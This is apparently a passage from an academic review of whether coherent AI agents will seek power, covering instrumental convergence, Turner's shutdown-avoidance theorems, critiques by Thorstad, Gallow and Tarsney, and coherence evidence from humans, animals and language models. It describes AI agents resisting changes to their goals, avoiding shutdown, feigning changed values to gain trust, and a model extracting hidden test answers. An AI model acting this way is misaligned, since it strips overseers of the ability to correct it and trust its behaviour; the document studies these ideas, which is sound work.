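An agent might also change its final goals for purely practical reasons. Usually it has a reason to keep them, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Bostrom lists some exceptions, such as when part of a goal takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider agents that might change their goals because they need others to trust or fear them.

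One of their examples is an AI that wants Alice to be nice to it. Suppose it gains 10 units of utility if she is nice and 2 if she is mean. It promises her a reward for being nice, and giving her the reward would lower its utility by 3 units. Once she has been nice, though, it would get 10 units by breaking the promise and only 7 by keeping it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets only 2.

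Now suppose the AI changes its utility function to subtract 5 units for breaking the promise, and lets Alice see the change. It would then get 5 units by breaking the promise and 7 by keeping it. Alice can now trust the AI, so she is nice and it ends up with 7 units, which is better than 2 even by its old utility function. Like Parfit's man who takes the drug, the AI gains by becoming an agent that will later act against its original aims.

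An AI might change its utility function so that others treat it better. For this to work, it must expect the change to serve its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of its new utility function. Its goals will then depend partly on its intelligence, since a less intelligent agent might not see the advantage of changing them.

Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. According to the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. According to the weak version, each combination is possible in at least one environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not need anyone's trust, so it could keep whatever goal it had. An AI with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goal somewhat.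 In fierce competition among many equals, an AI might have to give up nearly all of its original goal to survive, and the survivors might end up with almost the same goals.

These goals need not be good. An AI might acquire a desire for revenge so that others take its threats seriously. It would also serve its original goal better if it could convince others that it had changed when it had not. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI that wanted only paperclips comes to care about people, then searches its own code for any mechanism its earlier self might have hidden to change it back. People could rely on such a change only if they could check it and the AI still needed their trust when it decided whether to change.

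## Whether coherence predicts behaviour, including power-seeking

If a coherent agent can want almost anything, knowing that it is coherent may not help predict what it will do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in 2018, in reply to writers who had argued that a superintelligent system would look to us like an expected utility maximiser and that such maximisers are dangerous. Shah argued that everything looks like an expected utility maximiser if we can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour.

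### A utility function for a robot that only twitches

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch left or right once a second, and its first three twitches are left, right, left. If we give that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven possible sequences of three twitches a utility of 0, the robot has done as well as it could. We can do the same for any behaviour over any length of time by giving a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot always does what it is disposed to do, and 0 to all the others.

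This robot has no goal in the ordinary sense. If it breaks down after two seconds, it has still done everything it was disposed to do, so its history has the highest possible utility and the robot has no reason to look for spare parts. A machine that wanted to twitch as many times as possible over the next century would have such a reason. Both machines maximise a utility function, but only the second would do better by lasting longer.

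The construction applies even to someone caught in a money pump, who pays to trade around a circle. She could prefer a history in which she makes exactly those trades to any other. Bales relies on the same fact when he denies that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour.

Shah did not conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. He thinks people will probably build systems with goals, but that the axioms of expected utility do not support this prediction, which is about people and their methods.

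Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, went further, calling coherent behaviour in the real world "an incoherent concept" in the title of an essay listed in LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*. One reason for such doubts is that transitivity concerns repeated choices among the same options, and nobody ever faces exactly the same options twice. A woman who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday may simply like variety. If we count Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea as different options, no behaviour can ever be inconsistent, but if we treat them as the same, much sensible behaviour will count as inconsistent.

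### Limiting what the utility function can cover

The usual reply is to allow only some utility functions. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), for example, assumes that the agent's utility depends only on the final state.

Suppose an agent can be in room A, B or C. Each hour it can stay or move to either of the other rooms, and only the room it is in at midnight matters. If its best policy is always to stay put, whichever room it starts in, then A must be worth at least as much as B, because the agent could have moved from A to B. B must also be worth at least as much as A, because the agent could have moved from B to A. The same reasoning applies to C, so all three rooms must be equally good. Always staying put is therefore never the best policy for an agent that cares which room it ends up in.

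To prove the general result, Wentworth and Lorell work backward from the end:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1)

Here V(S, t) is the value of being in state S at time t, and the maximum covers every state S′ the agent can reach in one step. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B from each of two states, and its policy picks A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable at that time, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. The theorem rules out exactly those policies for which a chain of such equalities links all the final states, because they can be optimal only for an agent that is indifferent among those states.

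The theorem permits many kinds of behaviour. For example, it allows an agent that stays in A or B but always moves from C to A, because this policy is optimal if A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0. It does exclude a robot that twitches in whichever room someone puts it, if the robot could have walked to the others.

The proof needs no traders or money pumps, and Wentworth and Lorell say it extends easily to agents that are only approximately optimal. But it assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in, and they admit that the proof fails without this assumption. They accept too that if the agent can get utility from the hours before midnight, every policy is optimal for some utility function. An agent that dislikes walking, for example, could sensibly stay in whichever room it started in. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* likewise derives constraints on an agent's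 values by counting only long-term utility.

So the theorem shows that coherence rules out some behaviour, but only for agents that mainly care about later results. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asks what reason there is to think a superintelligence would be such an agent. The theorem doesn't provide one, but training might, since developers often reward an agent for a result, such as a program that passes its tests, and an agent that wanders in circles gets fewer of these rewards.

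We could instead count only resources, such as money and energy, and call an agent incoherent if it gives them up for nothing. Yudkowsky's fruit trader fails this test because she ends up with fewer apples. The twitching robot also fails, because it drains its battery for nothing. But draining a battery is a mistake only for an agent that wants the energy for something else.

Another option is to prefer simple utility functions. If the robot picks each twitch at random, an hour of twitches takes 3,600 bits to record, and a utility function that singles out that sequence will almost certainly be about as long. "Wants to win at chess", by contrast, is a short description that helps to predict thousands of moves. This is a good reason to say that a chess program has a goal and the robot does not. However, a robot that always twitches left also has a very simple utility function, which is maximised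 as long as it never twitches right. That robot would not protect itself either, so a simple utility function is not enough reason to think that an agent cares about what happens later.

### What an agent with a lasting goal has reason to do

If an agent does care about the future, we can predict more. Omohundro expected AI systems with goals to try to improve themselves, become rational, protect themselves, keep their utility functions unchanged, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. He points out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to do so.

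Bostrom's convergent goals are survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal can make resources useful. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make and count them, then keep acquiring equipment to check the count. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and nothing else served its goal better.

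The reason for an agent to keep its goals is less obvious. Suppose an agent wants there to be as many trees as possible, and its owner is about to make it want flowers instead.

1. The agent predicts that if it still wants trees next year, it will plant 1,000 of them.
2. It predicts that if it wants flowers, it will plant only 10 trees.
3. It compares these futures using the goal it has now, by which 1,000 trees are better than 10.
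4. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, unless preventing it would cost more than 990 trees.

The agent does not need to value its goal for its own sake. It also does not matter that the agent would be content with flowers afterwards, because it wants trees when it decides.

Agents that change their goals to win trust are one exception, and Gallow describes another in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right button, and pressing that one changes her back. If she accepts these changes, she will press the left button every other turn, whereas protecting her goal would mean never pressing it.

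In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has given up a goal, it is not failing to pursue any goal it has, so it is hard to say when it was irrational. They may be right about what rationality requires. But to predict that the tree planter will protect its goal, it is enough that the planter can foresee the loss of 990 trees while it still wants them.

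### How much coherence these goals need

Very little of this depends on the axioms of expected utility. Suppose the planter prefers oaks to ashes, ashes to elms and elms to oaks, but would always rather have many more trees, whatever their kind. A trader could take its money by charging it for each swap around this cycle, but the planter would still see that it will plant nothing if someone switches it off, and that it could plant more if it owned more land. It would also resist the change to flowers, because its circular preferences about kinds of tree do not affect its preference for 1,000 trees over 10.

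An agent has a reason to survive only if it has a goal that extends into the future and some expectation that its own efforts will help. It has a reason to protect that goal only if it also judges the future by what it wants now. Resources, technology and better thinking are useful only if they help with the goal and the agent has time to acquire them. If Gallow's agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up a fortune first would be a mistake.

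Joe Carlsmith also emphasises planning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers the hypothesis that suitably strategic and intelligent agents will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. An agent can plan well enough to have these incentives and still violate the independence axiom in Allais's gambles.

Of the drives Omohundro describes, the drive to become rational is the most closely tied to coherence. Bostrom doubts that agents in general have it, since an agent that refuses to bet has little to lose from incoherent credences. Coherence also matters for exact predictions, because we would need something like a utility function to work out how large a risk of destruction an agent would accept for a given amount of land.

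### What Turner and colleagues proved

Even if power is useful for many goals, it might seldom be worth the trouble of getting it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this mathematically. Their agents move between a finite number of states and get a reward in each one. They measured the power that a state gives an agent like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

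V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, and that state's reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

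Turner and colleagues also wanted results that did not depend on one distribution of rewards, so they took a reward function and counted the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in one of three other states, and the four rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are 24 ways to assign them. A very patient agent goes to the state with reward 3, so it shuts down in 6 cases and stays on in 18. With 99 other states and 100 different rewards, it would shut down in only 1% of cases.

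They proved general versions of this. When one set of options contains a copy of another, with the states relabelled, the larger set gives the agent at least as much power in most reassignments. Under some further conditions, choosing the larger set also tends to be optimal. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward, for example, tend to avoid shutdown if they could settle in several other states instead. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most are unrelated to the game's normal score.

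It is not true by definition that a move leading to more power is more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second move still has a 2/3 chance of being optimal, because the first is a detour for most goals.

The theorems' conclusion that most goals favour staying on depends on counting every reassignment equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some reward functions are likelier than others, because designers usually try to choose good rewards. The theorems also concern optimal behaviour, which real trained systems rarely achieve in complicated settings. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

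### Thorstad on counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of supporting a prediction of catastrophe, which would require showing that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An agent that avoids being switched off need not seek that much power. He adds that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

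He also shows that the same counting can easily give the opposite result. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, where the agent can move freely among many states but can never leave, and does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the four-state example now has twelve, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in three-quarters of the reassignments. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland.

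A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the equal counting that the original argument needs. His objection seems decisive against anyone who takes probabilities directly from the theorems, because those probabilities depend on how finely we divide up the world.

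Thorstad adds that reassigning an agent's values among outcomes does not show what that agent could easily have wanted. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In three-quarters of the ways of shuffling those values among the four acts, he would value one of the crimes most. It does not follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing was never likely to shuffle his values.

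How reassuring this is about AI depends on how well training instils the intended values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic because language models understand instructions so well. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do under pressure to score well. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers in tests, even though it is far more capable than GPT-4o.

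### Random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what it would then be likely to do. He assumes that no possible world is likelier than another to satisfy the agent, that the probabilities for how much it likes each world are symmetric around the same average, and that how much it likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. The agent may also care about its own actions. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt that work to take over the planet.

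Given these assumptions, an agent that faces a single choice between two actions is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing power. With three or more actions, the agent is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance, at least if how much it likes each world follows a normal distribution. Suppose one action leads to a known world, while each of two others leads to one of two worlds with equal probability. The action with the known outcome is best about 37% of the time, and each gamble about 32%. A gamble's value is the average of its two worlds' values, so it is less often very high or very low.

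In sequences of choices, Gallow also finds biases toward keeping one's desires and toward having more choices later. For example, an agent might be able to take prize A now or go through a door and then choose between B and C. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the favourite is behind the door two times out of three. Surviving may leave more choices open than dying, so the bias toward more choices can favour survival in particular decisions. But Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better thinking, technology or resources. Thorstad reports him arguing that disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

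*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds somewhat more support for convergence. Tarsney also assumes an expected utility maximiser with random goals. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that any pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the agent's utilities for different outcomes are independent.

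Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as more power, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which would lead to roughly the same outcomes as its death.

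Tarsney and Gallow disagree mainly about whether to treat an agent's being dead and its being merely idle as the same outcome. If they are the same, survival can only add options. If the agent may care about the difference, as Gallow allows, it might prefer to be dead. Tarsney recognises that an agent could be averse to seeking power, but thinks that someone who knows nothing of its goals should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

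Tarsney proves that no measure of power can always predict what a random agent will do when it must give up some options to get others, as many real choices require. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice and leave the others equally likely. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that loves one outcome and cares nothing for the rest gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we need to know whether such agents are usually happy with most outcomes or with only a few.

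Tarsney's conclusion is stronger for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about almost any outcome it wanted with near certainty, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious downsides. But an agent with many rivals of similar strength would take large risks by seeking power, and might have to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet life.

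Sharadin (2024) rejects the worrying conclusions altogether. He considers two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal and argues that both undermine those conclusions.

### Coherence without power, and power without coherence

A coherent agent can easily fail to seek power. The twitching robot is one example. Another is an agent that wants only to be switched off and takes the first opportunity. A third might care only about the next minute, so gaining power would take too long to be useful to it. An agent that cares about the distant future might still value people's control over their own lives more than anything it could gain by taking that control away. All of these agents could satisfy every axiom of expected utility.

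An incoherent agent can also seek power, as the tree planter with circular preferences does when it buys land. Bales's company board could have circular preferences among three plans and still unanimously want more money, because money would help with all three.

Some kinds of incoherence would make it harder for an agent to gain power. Suppose an agent wants to plant trees on even days and dig them up on odd days. Money is useful to it every day, since it needs a spade for both jobs. But it would have trouble saving for anything large, because each day it could spend its money undoing the previous day's work.

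## Evidence from humans and other animals

If intelligence helps agents notice and remove inconsistencies, more intelligent people should be more coherent than less intelligent ones, and people should be more coherent than ants. The relationship seems positive but weak among people, and is hard to find across species.

### Biases that intelligence does not remove

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies of whether people with higher cognitive ability are less prone to well-known reasoning errors. Many of the errors did not correlate with ability, but in a further experiment, people with higher ability tended to avoid some errors. The table gives examples of both kinds of error.

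| Error | Example | Less common in abler people? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction effect | Thinking that a flood caused by an earthquake is likelier than a flood | No |
| Framing effect | Accepting an operation that 90% of patients survive, but not one that kills 10% | No |
| Certainty effect | Making Allais's pair of choices | No |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
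| Probability matching | Guessing red 70% of the time when 70% of the balls are red | Yes |
| Belief bias | Calling an argument valid because its conclusion is true | Yes |

The three errors that ability did not reduce are all failures of coherence. The conjunction effect violates the laws of probability, the certainty effect violates the independence axiom, and framing makes a choice depend on how the options are worded.

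The difference may arise because some errors are easier to spot from the question alone. If 70% of draws are red, someone who guesses red 70% of the time is right on 58% of draws (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who always guesses red is right on 70%, and a clever person can work this out. But a person who hears only that 90% of patients survive has nothing to compare her answer with. The British Psychological Society article on intelligence tests reports that framing and several other classic effects are largely independent of intelligence in experiments where each participant sees only one version of a question. Such experiments show that intelligence does little to make people look for conflicts among their possible answers, but not that intelligent people ignore conflicts they have noticed.

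The participants were also university students. A commenter on lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011) quotes the researchers' caveat that such samples contain too many people of average and above-average ability. A narrow range of ability makes correlations look smaller. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, a correlation of 0.30 in the whole population would fall to about 0.16 among people whose abilities varied half as much. This could hide some modest relationships, but probably not large ones.

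Stanovich concludes that rationality is a separate trait from intelligence. Part of the evidence comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that the test predicted errors on a wide range of reasoning tasks better than measures of cognitive ability did. A habit of stopping to check may therefore matter more than cognitive ability for avoiding these errors.

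Rationality and intelligence still overlap. In the same research, the reflection test had a correlation of 0.40 with cognitive ability. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) notes that measures of rationality generally correlate with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that rationality might at first glance seem to be part of fluid intelligence. There is therefore a stronger case against treating an IQ score as a measure of coherence than for treating rationality and intelligence as distinct traits.

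### Budget choices in a Dutch sample

Most of these tasks test for one error at a time. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) instead measured how close each person's choices, taken together, came to maximising some utility function. They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems online. In each problem, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would count. Points were usually cheaper in one account, and the prices changed from problem to problem.

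Suppose Anna has 100 tokens to spend in each of two problems. In the first, a point costs one token in account X and two in account Y, and she buys 20 points in X and 40 in Y. In the second, a point costs two tokens in X and one in Y, and she buys 40 points in X and 20 in Y. She could have bought the second bundle in the first problem for 80 tokens, so she seems to prefer the first bundle. But she could also have bought the first bundle in the second problem for 80 tokens, so she seems to prefer the second bundle. If she always wants more points, no utility function fits both choices.

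The score measures how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction of this kind, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1. If Anna's budgets were 20% smaller, neither rejected bundle would leave her any tokens to spare, so her score is 0.80.

The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Less educated participants scored 2.6 percentage points lower than more educated ones, and older participants scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. Choi and colleagues compare the Dutch average with the result of an earlier laboratory experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. The students and staff in that experiment averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 problems and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

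Households also had 15% to 19% more wealth on average when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after the researchers allowed for income, education and occupation. Adding measures of risk tolerance and conscientiousness hardly changed the estimate. This result fits the view that inconsistency makes people lose things they want, but some other ability could make people both consistent in experiments and good with money.

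Among the 467 participants who had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.193), so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. The researchers mention a similar correlation, about 0.22, between IQ and another kind of consistency in choices about risk and delay.

A perfect score also does not require sensible preferences. Someone who puts everything into account X every time scores 1, even though account Y is just as likely to count and would often give her more points. A person can also score 1 without maximizing expected utility, for example if she violates the independence axiom because she dreads disappointment.

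### Slime moulds, worms and ants

An agent with a fixed ranking should not switch its preference between two options because a worse one becomes available. Economists call this rule the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the independence axiom, which is about gambles.

Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested whether a third option changes how *Physarum polycephalum*, a brainless slime mould made of a single giant cell, chooses between two others. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, they offered it a patch of 3% oatmeal in the dark and a patch of 5% oatmeal under bright light, which damages the cell. The slime moulds chose each patch about equally often. When the researchers added a patch of 1% oatmeal in the dark, few chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% patch and 20% chose the 5% patch.

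Beekman and Latty (2015) conclude in *Brainless but Multi-Headed* that organisms compare options with each other instead of giving each a fixed value, and that they can do this without neurons. But the experiment does not show a strict violation of the axioms, because an agent that is exactly indifferent between two foods may pick either for any reason.

The evidence from a tiny worm is clearer. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses of three smells, worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers checked that these circular preferences did not come from combining worms whose rankings were each consistent but differed from one another, which is how they arise for Bales's company board.

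Other animals do better on some tests. Bateson (2002) found no violation of transitivity in starlings, although adding a third option strengthened their preference for their favourite over their second choice. Hemingway (2021) notes that researchers have also found decoy effects in frogs and fish, but that the conditions producing them are still poorly understood.

Ant colonies can be more consistent than the ants in them. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered 26 colonies a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. Ants like dark nests and small entrances, and the colonies split about equally. Adding a nest that was clearly worse than one of these had no effect. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*,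 Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave the same kind of choice to colonies and to lone ants. The lone ants switched their preference after visiting the worse nest, but the colonies did not.

According to Pratt, an ant colony is consistent partly because each ant usually visits only one nest and so has nothing to compare it with. If she likes the nest, she recruits other ants, and the colony moves to the nest that gathers enough support.

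In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) offer another explanation, which doesn't require ants to be more intelligent than slime moulds. In both slime moulds and ant colonies, support for an option attracts more support. In their mathematical model, the best strength for this feedback depends on the number of options, so adding an option can change which one wins. Slime moulds have strong feedback, because a tube that carries more fluid grows thicker and then carries even more. Ants recruit each other slowly, one at a time, so their feedback is weaker and their preferences are more stable.

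Consistency did not always make the colonies better at choosing, either. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* mentions an earlier finding that colonies chose better than lone ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference was obvious.

These experiments give little support to the rankings in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, in which people tended to judge simpler creatures more coherent. A worm can have circular preferences, and a colony of ants can avoid a mistake that a single ant makes.

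### Why people may break the axioms more than animals

Stanovich reads the animal evidence more favourably. In 2013 he argued that animals largely satisfy the axioms and that people violate them more often because human minds are more complex. He gave three reasons.

People take more of the context into account than other animals do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse an offer of $2 as unfair. Someone who does this but would happily pick up $2 in the street seems to have inconsistent preferences about whether $2 is better than nothing. Stanovich cites an experiment in which chimpanzees playing a version of the game seemed to take whatever they could get. If chimpanzees ignore fairness, it is easier for them to make consistent choices about food.

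People also care about what things symbolise. A widow might refuse $5,000 for her wedding ring, though she would not pay $500 for an identical one. People also have preferences about their own preferences, like Stanovich's example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but would rather not want it. If he smokes on some days and throws his cigarettes away on others, his choices conflict. An animal without preferences about its own preferences could avoid this kind of conflict.

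This explains some human inconsistency well, and it suggests that a more capable agent could look less coherent because it notices more. But it does not explain the slime mould's inconsistency, since the slime mould presumably has no symbols or second thoughts. Nor does it make every human violation sensible. Someone who prefers 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 has chosen the worse chance without responding to any subtle feature of the situation.

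### What counts as the same option

The ultimatum player's choices no longer conflict if her options are described as "accept an insulting offer" and "find $2". Some apparent inconsistencies in animals disappear in the same way. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, trace such inconsistencies in starlings to changes in the birds' state. For example, a bird that has just had a run of poor food will be hungrier and may reasonably choose differently from a well-fed one.

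The other options present can also carry useful information. Suppose a bird can eat a nut, which takes ten minutes to open and gives 10 units of energy, or a berry, which takes one minute and gives 3. If no other food is likely to turn up, it should take the nut. Now suppose there is also a bitter seed nearby, and seeds of this kind are usually found where a fruit worth 9 units will fall within five minutes. The bird should eat the berry and then the fruit, which gives it 12 units in the time it would have spent on the nut. The bird is still getting as much energy as it can, even though its choice between the nut and the berry depends on a seed it will never eat.

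*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that animals gathering food at the highest possible rate can also violate transitivity. According to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, the best policy for some foods is to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, because each food may vanish or reappear. An animal that ranked these foods in a fixed order would gather less.

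Any behaviour is consistent under a fine enough description, as with the woman who picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. The Dutch experiment shows how much people's measured consistency can depend on the description. Each account was equally likely to count, so 20 points in X and 40 in Y is the same gamble as 40 in X and 20 in Y. When Choi and colleagues also scored participants on whether they treated such pairs alike, the average consistency score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

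A reasonable test of a finer description is whether it predicts anything new. If hunger explains the starlings' choices, feeding them the same amount before each choice should make their preferences stable. If the ultimatum player objects to unfairness, she should be more willing to accept $2 when a computer picked the split at random. A description that separates two options only because the agent treated them differently predicts nothing about the agent's next choice.

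### From animals to machines

People are far more capable than any other animal and still violate the axioms, so an agent can be very capable without being fully coherent. The ant colonies show that an agent can also have stable preferences without much intelligence. But the human correlations are a poor guide to how coherent a much more intelligent agent would be. They come from people with broadly similar brains, none of whom can check thousands of their own choices in a second or rewrite themselves, as Omohundro expects advanced AI to do.

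Evolution also differs from training. Like market competition, it tends not to remove harmless inconsistencies, and a choice that researchers set up in a laboratory may be rare in the wild. Developers could train a system for consistency directly, as nobody does with children, by giving it the same choice in many wordings and penalising it when its answers differ. But a language model that learns from human writing may also pick up human biases.

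It also matters whether selection acts on individuals or groups. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* cautions that worker ants rarely decide alone and did not evolve to do well as individuals. If developers reward a team of AI agents for its joint results, the team could likewise be more consistent than its members, and tests of one member would be weak evidence about the team.

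A starling gets hungrier or fuller during an experiment, which can change its preferences. Machines are easier to test in this respect because researchers can begin every trial with a fresh copy of the same model, unaffected by earlier trials. Researchers still have to decide which differences in wording or context a sensible agent could care about.

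## Evidence from the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time and found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models get larger. Studies from 2026 also found orderly rankings, but they cast doubt on how far the order extends and whether it affects the models' other behaviour.

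### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short statements, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two at a time, in both orders, and told it to reply only "A" or "B", usually asking each question ten times. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's value to the chooser varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average:

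P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), or about an 84% chance that the model chooses the horse. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

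The method treats the other 16% of choices as random variation around a single ranking. It also has to treat any cycle as an error, because the averages are ordinary numbers, which cannot form a cycle. If a model picks "A" whichever outcome is there, the two orders average out to 50%, which the method counts as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging the orders by showing that utilities fitted to the averaged choices predict other choices much better. That is a good reason to average, but the fitted ranking then describes a model's choices over both orders, while a user normally sees only one.

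Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. The fitting method does not guarantee this, because it infers utilities from how reliably a model prefers one outcome to another, not how strongly. Someone might choose $11 over $10 every time while preferring it only slightly.

The list of outcomes probably kept the number of cycles down. It includes an asteroid devastating the Earth, which is easy to rank below a horse or a kayak. But the smaller models chose from the same list and had more cycles, so the list alone doesn't explain why larger models had fewer.

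In one experiment, however, when the researchers offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, hyperbolic discounting described larger models' choices better than smaller models'. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, an agent divides a sum by one plus the number of months it must wait. It values $1,000 in 12 months at about $77 and $1,500 in 13 months at about $107, so it plans to wait for the $1,500. A year later, it values the $1,000 at $1,000 and the $1,500 at $750, so it takes the $1,000. The researchers did not test for such reversals, but an agent that always discounted like this would keep abandoning its plans.

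### Which rules hold in portfolio choices

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios. The models were given each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation and had to choose one without reasoning first. The table gives the range of scores across models, where 1 is perfect.

| Property | What a perfect score requires | Scores |
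|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Always naming one of the listed options | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | Having no circular preferences | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Choosing equally often between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
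| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a worse one is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

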